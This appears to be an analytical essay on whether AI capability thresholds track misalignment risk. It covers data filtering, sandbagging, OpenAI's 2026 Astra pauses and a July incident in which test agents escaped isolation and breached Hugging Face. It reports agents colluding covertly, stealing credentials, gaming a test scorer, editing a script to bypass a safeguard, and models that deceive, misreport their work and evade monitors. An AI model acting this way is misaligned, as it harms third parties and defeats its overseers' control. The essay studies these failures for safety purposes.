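O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as names of pathogens. The strictest version deleted all flagged documents,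 about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final stage. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only about 5% of that stage's data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

The researchers then used WMDP's biology questions, the same source Ren and colleagues used, but removed many that a model could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did about as well as chance in the hardest format, where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

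Across ordinary models, knowledge of dangerous biology rose almost in step with general capability, but a fairly crude filter separated the two, which is direct evidence against relying on the correlation.

The filtered models also resisted learning the removed material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as methods that suppress knowledge after training. Knowledge that a model has only learned not to show tends to come back quickly under such training, so the filtered models seem not to have had the knowledge in the first place.

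The models tested were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and the filter may not work as cleanly on much larger ones. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers included the relevant passage in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool could recover some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, developers cannot expect filtering to remove misalignment the way it removes knowledge of virology.

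Researchers are also developing more precise tools for removing knowledge from a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) steer a chosen kind of knowledge into certain parameters during training, then delete those parameters. They used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the training text was mislabeled, the method kept more useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of targeted knowledge removed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a related idea to models built from many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which run at a time. Training puts the hazardous knowledge into designated experts, which the developer can remove.

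If a model has removable parts, its developer could release a reduced version and use the complete one for its own research. A threshold test on the released version would then provide little information about the model running inside the company.

Filtering biology out of a model's training data is a good defence against misuse, perhaps one of the best for models whose weights anyone can download. It also makes the biology threshold a worse proxy for misalignment risk. The security controls that OpenAI requires at High in biology might also hinder an escape, but a filtered model won't trigger them through its biology capability, however good it has become at planning, coding or deceiving people.

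### Attempts on cyber ability

Cyber ability looks harder to isolate than knowledge of how to enhance a virus. That knowledge comes from a fairly small set of papers, whereas much of what a hacker needs to know is how software works and fails, which every good programming model learns.

Training a model to lose specific knowledge has had some success. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports greatly reducing a model's performance on WMDP's offensive cybersecurity questions, with minimal effect elsewhere, including on questions about ordinary computing. But this result, too, comes from a question-answering test, and the method is applied to a model that has already been trained. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, which is the usual argument for filtering the training data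 instead.

Removing a skill can also appear to succeed because the model has become less capable in general. *UNBIND* (2026), which studies how to make models forget particular pieces of code, points out that a model may stop reproducing the code because it has become a worse programmer. A developer claiming to have removed only hacking skill would have to show that the model still writes and repairs ordinary software as well as before.

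Anthropic tried to selectively reduce the cyber capabilities of a commercial model. In April 2026 it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious, previously unknown software flaws, to keep it away from malicious users. ITPro quotes the company as saying that while training its next general release, Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarises the results as better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber. Selective reduction could explain that pattern, but so could an uneven upgrade, and outsiders cannot tell how much the experiment contributed without a normally trained version for comparison.

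Later models provide some evidence for the opposite. Claude Opus 5 did better on cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the system card, the document that describes the model's tests, Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for these tasks and that its skill in them probably reflects general improvement. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill. If these explanations are correct, a developer can make a model better at hacking without trying to, as would happen in the deep world.

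According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model led on tests of coding and office work but remained behind Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in cybersecurity. The system card attributes much of this gap to exploiting vulnerabilities, where Opus 5 was substantially behind even though it had become better at finding them.

A model needs working exploits to escape a guarded network. One that writes excellent code but weak exploits is therefore less likely to break out, so its failure to reach a cyber threshold is useful evidence about the risk of escape.

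Selective removal therefore seems to weaken the proxy most where it was already poor. Developers can remove much of a model's biology knowledge, but a model doesn't need biology to escape. They have not shown that they can remove hacking skill, which a model needs most to escape, while leaving it a first-rate programmer. This could change, since the published work on cyber is recent and Anthropic was only experimenting.

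### A model that hides what it can do

The argument so far assumes that tests reveal a model's abilities, but a misaligned model might sandbag, or underperform on purpose, if it expects a high cyber score to lead to tighter monitoring or a halt to training. Sandbagging is easier for a model that recognises which tasks are tests, an ability called evaluation awareness.

A test's overall error rate is a poor guide to misalignment risk if the errors fall on the misaligned models. Suppose ten models can all break out of a guarded network, but only nine do their best in tests and the tenth deliberately fails. The test detects the ability in 90% of them, which a developer worried about criminals might find acceptable. But the model it misses is the one most likely to use the ability against its developer.

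A central complaint in Collman, Rogero and Brewer's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is that five company frameworks, dating from 2023 to early 2025, tended to treat a test result as an upper bound on a model's ability. They argue that it is a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. The frameworks also made little allowance for dangerous models that pass as safe. They expect highly capable models to be able to sandbag, which would make tests least trustworthy after a big leap in capability, when developers most need them.

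Models increasingly notice that they are being tested, although the evidence is mixed. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, relays Anthropic's observation that the model said it might be in a test more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos had. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seems to have thought Petri was wrong. Counting these statements also misses cases where a model notices a test but doesn't mention it.

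Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would have predicted. The models' beliefs about what was being tested seemed to explain part of the difference. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

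That finding concerns obedience and is not direct evidence about hidden abilities. It does show that a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves a little better when observed. Ranking models correctly is also not enough to apply a fixed threshold, because the developer has to know whether a particular model is above it.

### Stronger tests and safety margins

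Developers can reasonably reply that good testing does not depend on the model's cooperation. Testers can remove a model's refusals, give it better tools, and keep the best of many attempts at a task. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on the task. This makes sandbagging harder because the training changes the model wherever its answers fall short, whether or not it was holding back. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which small amounts of fine-tuning were particularly effective at bringing out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning took much longer to work on their own filtered models, so it can help distinguish a model that doesn't know something from one that isn't showing it.

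Fine-tuning needs examples of success, or at least a reliable way to recognise it. Success is easy to recognise in cyber tests, because an exploit either opens the system or does not. It is much harder to produce a large set of correct examples of hiding from a monitor, because success means that nobody noticed. Elicitation is therefore probably strongest for the ability a cyber threshold already measures and weakest for the abilities it leaves out.

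Carelessness can also make elicitation weak. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the Opus 5 system card, Zvi rejects some failed experiments as reassurance because a sensible user would have stepped in rather than let the model sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study. A developer that does less than such a user has not found the upper limit of the model's ability, even if the model was trying.

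A developer that thinks its tests might miss some of a model's ability can also require protections at a level well below the dangerous one. This works against unintentional errors, such as those from weak tools or too few attempts, as long as the developer knows roughly how large the error could be. It works less well against a model that deliberately underperforms, since the model could also keep its score below the lower threshold.

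A margin still helps if models reach the early threshold before they learn to sandbag well. The developer can then get a result it trusts and put protections in place before the tests become doubtful. Collman and colleagues think this window may be narrow or may not exist. Nobody has measured it. The size of the steps between models also matters. If one model is clearly below the early threshold and the next is clearly above the dangerous one, the developer has no time in between to add protections.

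OpenAI's auditor agents change the task and its surroundings, watch what the model does, and adapt the next attempt. This should make it harder for a model to recognize a test from a few familiar signs. But OpenAI acknowledges that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the testers have to keep improving too.

Because a model's abilities are correlated, developers can also check for sandbagging with little extra effort by comparing its score in one area with the score its other abilities predict. If a model's coding, mathematics and general reasoning all predict a cyber score of about 80 and it scores 40, the developer should investigate why. To avoid suspicion, a sandbagging model would have to lower its scores across many related tests, including the ones that make it look useful. The check depends on accurate predictions, however,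 and recent models of similar strength do differ for innocent reasons. Selective training weakens it further. A company that has deliberately reduced its model's hacking skill expects a low cyber score, so that score wouldn't show whether the model had lost the skill or was hiding it.

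## Checking whether crossing a threshold slows or scrutinises development

When an AI company says it has slowed down, it may have stopped training a model, barred staff from using it, or only delayed its launch. Delaying the launch alone does little to protect against a misaligned model or a dishonest executive, because the company can keep training in the meantime.

Checking a claim that a threshold delayed development means finding out which work stopped, for how long, who had to wait, and why. The reason matters because a pause that would have happened anyway is no evidence in favour of thresholds. Companies usually give a reason, but they have an interest in crediting their own policies. Their account can be checked against dates, since a test result cannot have caused a pause that began before anyone had the result. It can also be checked against the models a restriction covers. The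 threshold probably caused the restriction if it covers only models at the threshold, but something else probably played a part if it covers many others.

GPT-6 Astra is the best case for checking this because OpenAI published several dated posts about it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber ability.

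### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI was already slowing down before the threshold applied. Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

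On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. It announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky or misaligned actions wherever it worked as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra.

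On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

The table separates these measures by the reasons OpenAI gave. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to updating its weights.

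| Measure | How long it lasted | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research-cluster inference that could run code or use internet tools | From just after the July break-in, with work resuming case by case | The break-in |
| Pausing RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | The break-in, according to the September post; the August post also mentions Astra's cyber results |
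| Holding back the largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The need for more evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible Critical ability |
| Requiring the strictest isolation for Astra and cyber models | In force by 18 August | Astra's possible Critical ability |
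| Monitoring all Astra inference that uses tools | From 7 August onwards | Astra's possible Critical ability |

### Which measures the threshold caused

Press accounts disagree about the two-week pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects it to the break-in, while eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* connects it to the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's August post partly supports both accounts, since it lists the break-in and the Astra evidence together, along with rapid progress in the company's research. In September, OpenAI wrote more specifically that it had paused after the break-in to harden its training infrastructure.

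Judging by the dates, the break-in is the more likely cause of the pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so if it lasted two full weeks, it began by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July. The pause also covered other models besides Astra. But neither of OpenAI's posts gives a start date, and staff may have seen worrying Astra results before the company formally reached its conclusion.

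Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested another reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Concern about misalignment may explain the hold on the largest run better than the break-in or the threshold does, because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

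The threshold's effect on Astra itself is much clearer. OpenAI says the extra monitoring began on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and that it imposed the strictest isolation because of that possibility. Isolation means running the model in a closed-off environment, so that a breach of one part does not open a route to the internet or other internal networks.

These restrictions held up OpenAI's own researchers. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said they would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there". But OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. A delay is more useful if it holds up work on new abilities for longer than work on safety.

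OpenAI did not announce a complete halt, although its framework requires one at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI made the formal Critical designation only on 1 September, in the same post where it declared the safeguards good enough for release. The company deserves credit for acting on a suspicion almost four weeks earlier, but outsiders have not seen it apply the full halt to a model that it had firmly placed at Critical and whose safeguards were unfinished.

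The effect on the public release is also hard to measure, because OpenAI had not given a launch date when it made its August statement. Astra was still unreleased on 7 August and came out on 3 September, so the threshold could have delayed the release by at most 27 days, and possibly by much less.

### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

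Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to monitored inference. If monitored inference used 40 of every 100 units of a company's computing power, monitoring would take about 8 more units. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. A spokesperson said the cost concerned internal research and the company would not pass it on to customers.

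Only part of this burden comes from the threshold. OpenAI requires monitoring of RL training and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other inference in which Astra used tools, including its everyday work for staff. This extension matters for misalignment because a model doing routine engineering may have real access to the company's systems.

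Monitoring that permanently uses this much compute does little to slow development. A company short of chips might train a little less, but one that can buy more may not slow down at all. The monitoring is more valuable as scrutiny, since it gives OpenAI a chance to see what its models do between formal tests.

### A threshold without a pause

Anthropic had handled a threshold very differently the year before. On 22 May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the model the same day. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with CBRN weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore added classifiers aimed at such weapons and stronger security around the weights.

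Both companies acted before they were sure, as a cautious developer should when a result is borderline. Anthropic already had its protections ready, so crossing the threshold led to added safeguards at launch but no announced halt in training. At OpenAI, some researchers lost weeks while the company upgraded its research environments, which were not ready for Astra.

A developer that prepares well may pass a threshold with hardly any delay. This is the best outcome for misuse risk, since customers get the model and the safeguards together. It does much less to reduce structural risk, because classifiers have little effect on it. A threshold is likely to cause the longest delay when the developer has prepared badly, which is not a desirable way to slow development.

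### The September pause

In September OpenAI stopped a wider range of work than it had in August, this time because of an agent's actions. On 20 September the agent was training on a search task with only a stored copy of the web available. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it looked for other routes. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot.

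Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said it aimed to raise alerts within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The September alert met the first target, but OpenAI took much longer to stop the run than the rule for the most serious alerts allows, if that rule applied.

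IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. After that assumption failed, the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

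The reports again differ on the background to the pause. Condon stresses that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI explained the pause by citing the events of 20 September. Public pressure over the government sites may have contributed, but no account links the pause to a new capability result.

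OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's count of 11 days for the pause. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the single affected run. It decided on the wider pause later and disclosed it on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

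Even so, OpenAI's red-teaming agents discovered in that time unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own configuration, which let them escape their closed environments, move between systems and reach the internet. A misaligned model could have used the same weaknesses. OpenAI said that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out routes that take more effort.

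The September pause depended on someone noticing what the agent was doing, which OpenAI's monitoring made possible. But the general rule for tool-using RL on models at Sol's level or above would probably have covered this run whether or not Astra was Critical, so the threshold seems to have contributed little to the pause.

### A model that failed on alignment

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet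 the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

Jain also described a trade-off with "model laziness", in which a model gives up when a task gets hard, according to Mint. OpenAI wanted a more persistent model, but persistence can also make a model carry on when it should stop and ask. A cyber test could easily miss this problem, or even reward it, because persistence helps a model finish an attack.

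GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved on 20 September, so these were separate decisions. The threshold might still have indirectly influenced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI had said that a model with Astra's cyber ability needed a very high standard of alignment, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a standard that OpenAI had raised partly for that reason. But Jain's published explanation is about scope and honesty and doesn't mention a capability threshold.

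It is also unclear how much the decision slowed development. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had scrapped the release, whereas the word "shelved" leaves open a later release. Jain said the bar was particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. A model that misses that bar can still be used inside the company.

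### Conditions for release

A sceptic could argue that a threshold mostly sets what a company must finish before it can sell a model. Three days after the August statement, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to release Astra eventually. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that by 1 September the company was promising to release the model soon, with the strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers. The Critical finding changed the safeguards and probably the date, but OpenAI still released its most capable model within a month.

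A condition for release can still protect people if it is hard to meet, even though the sceptic is right about Astra. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing AI development means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than imposing a fixed delay. She thought a two-week pause could be long enough and a six-month one too short, depending on what the company had to fix. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, doubted that companies would always take the time they need. He told Axios that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would affect how long such efforts last.

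Developers can also change the conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Its stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

The reason deserves serious attention, and METR's 2023 primer raised the same worry. But companies nearly always have rivals, so they can make this argument almost every time a pause would set them back. A pledge that gives way to it provides little assurance against structural risk, because the competition used to justify not slowing down is itself the danger.

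Six months later the two companies reached different conclusions about pausing. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause. Both companies' models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, although Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. The comparison shows how much a developer's judgement of its own safeguards matters when there is no firm rule. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's written halt caused the difference, since the break-in explains much of what OpenAI did.

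OpenAI's rules may not be firm either. It announced that it would change its framework while Astra was testing the existing one. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Changing a framework can improve it, and the 2025 text needed more on misalignment during training. But a company can also use a change to weaken a threshold just as a model approaches it.

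### What scrutiny can add

Thresholds can help without a long delay if they make a developer examine its model more closely. OpenAI responded to the Critical result within a day, probably faster than if it had first had to agree on what level of ability was alarming. The public and the White House learned about Astra's likely abilities before its release. OpenAI also introduced what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use. This partly meets METR's demand that testing of a model begin before the company's own employees get access to it.

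Outside testers can find things that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI ran a simulated cyber evaluation with honeypots, which are tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people then install. Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within one kind of boundary and cross another, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would be too confident in Astra.

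Outside scrutiny has limits, even when a company cooperates. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

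The evidence OpenAI published with Astra showed that the model was less monitorable than Sol and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI released Astra anyway, reasoning that these findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. That judgement may have been reasonable, but the Preparedness Framework had a fixed level for cyber ability and none for monitorability, so OpenAI did not have to stop when it found that its model had become harder to oversee.

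## Testing whether safeguards against users also stop the model

Whether a safeguard against malicious users also hinders a misaligned model depends on what the safeguard inspects and whether the developer runs it where the model is working.

### What each safeguard assumes

| Safeguard | Where it expects the threat to be | What it does if the model is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In a user's request | Little, unless the model also refuses to act on its own plans |
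| Classifiers | In the text that enters or leaves the model | Block dangerous content whoever wanted it, but miss harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Account checks | In a customer's identity or history | Almost nothing, because the account is genuine |
| Weight security | Outside the company, or in a single employee | Makes it harder to send the weights out, though the model starts inside |
| Monitoring | In a pattern of requests or actions | Can catch the model if the monitor looks for misalignment and staff act on its alerts |
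| Isolation | Inside the closed environment | Limits the damage until the model finds a way out |

Refusal training now works much better against people who try to misuse a model. OpenAI reported in September that, in its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But a misaligned model may cause harm without ever receiving a harmful request. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about 6 per 10,000 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get past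 a safeguard. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address this, because the harm comes from the method the model chooses. OpenAI uses separate training to teach its models to respect restrictions and stay within their assigned scope.

Classifiers are more promising because they are separate systems that can keep working when the model's own judgement fails. Exploit code looks much the same whether a criminal asked for it or the model wrote it for its own purposes. A cyber classifier could therefore catch a model hacking its way out of a network, but it could easily miss one that reads private messages with a password it has found. A biology classifier would probably miss both.

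Of the safeguards against users, account checks work least well against the model itself. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, but a model working inside the company has no suspicious customer history. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used login credentials they had found exposed online. The credentials belonged to real users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

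Security that stops people from stealing a model's weights should also make it harder for the model to take them. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, which protects them from anyone who copies the files without the key. But the weights have to be usable on the machines that run the model, so a model that took control of those machines might still reach them. On 19 July, agents in an OpenAI test gained administrator rights over part of the company's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This is the kind of access that weight security is supposed to deny. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test and were not after the weights, so the incident doesn't show that they could have taken them.

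Monitoring can target either misuse by users or unauthorised behaviour by the model. OpenAI has given its monitors more context on high-risk users so that they can catch cyber abuse spread over several conversations. A separate set of classifiers checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If these classifiers pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the product may ask the user to review the action before Astra continues. This is sensible when the user is honest and the model is overeager, but it offers little protection if the user wants the harm. A safeguard against either the user or the model can therefore depend on the other being trustworthy.

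Isolation depends least on motives, since a network barrier works the same way against a hacker or a model. The barrier still has to withstand the skills of whatever is inside. The agents in the July tests had no direct internet access but could reach a shared internal service that had it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to attack a program through a particular flaw. Agents running on both models got out of their closed environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and the next day linked it to the break-in.

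The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and Sol powered the rest.

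Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail for using any other approach. But many had received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack was misaligned behavior, and it required the hacking skills that a cyber threshold measures.

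OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production classifiers. A classifier that blocks exploit code would hide how well a model can write it, and OpenAI needed to know the model's full ability so that it could decide which safeguards the model required. The agents also ran without the system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says that research workloads often lack production safeguards.

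To find out whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold for hacking, a developer has to remove the relevant safeguards and give the model hard hacking tasks. During the test, a misaligned model could do a lot of damage, and the developer has to rely on isolation and monitoring to prevent it.

OpenAI's framework did not clearly require more. The company had not designated any model as Critical, the level at which safeguards must be in place during development. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, which is certainly large-scale, but it isn't clear that a capability test counts as deployment.

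### Warnings before the breach

The behaviour had started months earlier, in training. In May some agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May agents had used that service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later.

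Another warning came when the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and launched a rebuilt version. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. It now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The company had ways of detecting trouble in June. The larger failure was that people saw part of what was happening and judged it safe to continue.

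OpenAI's alerts don't seem to have ended the attack either. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an unexpected external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

### What OpenAI's replays found

After the incident, OpenAI checked how its safeguards would have handled it. It ran some on records of the agents' behaviour and tested others in new experiments. The checks produced four main results.

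- The production cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe.
- With the system prompt and software from Codex, models tried to compromise infrastructure outside their task less than 1% as often as they did with the simpler research prompts.
- Codex's automatic review, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.
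- The chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI had deployed by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI calls the second and third results preliminary. In September it made a stronger claim, saying it believed its production safeguards at the time of the incident "would have prevented" it.

These results are a good argument for misuse thresholds. OpenAI had built cyber classifiers to stop malicious customers, but the classifiers could also recognise dangerous work by agents with no malicious customer behind them. OpenAI already used them in its products, so extending them to research would have been much easier than inventing new safeguards.

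Sceptics can also cite these results, because OpenAI's own test environment, where the agents did the damage, lacked safeguards that customers had. The agents there were working on hacking tasks with many of their restrictions removed, yet OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on staff who used models for coding and had paid less attention to research workloads.

Three of the four results also provide little evidence about whether misuse safeguards help with misalignment, because the protections involved address the model's own conduct. OpenAI's Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, automatic review catches risky actions, and chain-of-thought monitoring checks for signs of misalignment such as deception and sabotage. It is therefore less surprising that these protections would have helped. The classifier result is the clearest evidence that a defence against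 malicious users can also work against a misaligned model.

Even that evidence is limited, because every agent in ExploitGym was supposed to write exploits. The classifiers would probably also have flagged agents that attacked only their assigned program. They might have prevented the break-in just by making the test impossible to run. To measure hacking ability safely, OpenAI needs safeguards that allow an attack on the assigned program but stop an attack on another company. Automatic review and misalignment monitoring are better suited to making that distinction.

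The effect of the Codex prompt and software is large, but it is hard to say how much difference it would have made in July. If it had cut participation in the same proportion, about 7 of the 700 attackers would have remained. But the agents also influenced one another, so a handful might never have organised anything. During the busiest period, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined the attack. On the other hand, a single agent found both the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers.

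All four results come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that customers were safe. It also knew what to look for, and says this hindsight made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A replay also cannot show what the agents would have done if a safeguard had blocked them. They might have given up, or they might have looked for a way around it, as they did with the network controls.

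It also cannot show how staff would have reacted to an earlier alert, and in June they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly dismiss the most serious kind of alert. It is also building a system to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. These changes address failures to act on alerts, which better detection alone would not fix.

### What the outside investigation adds

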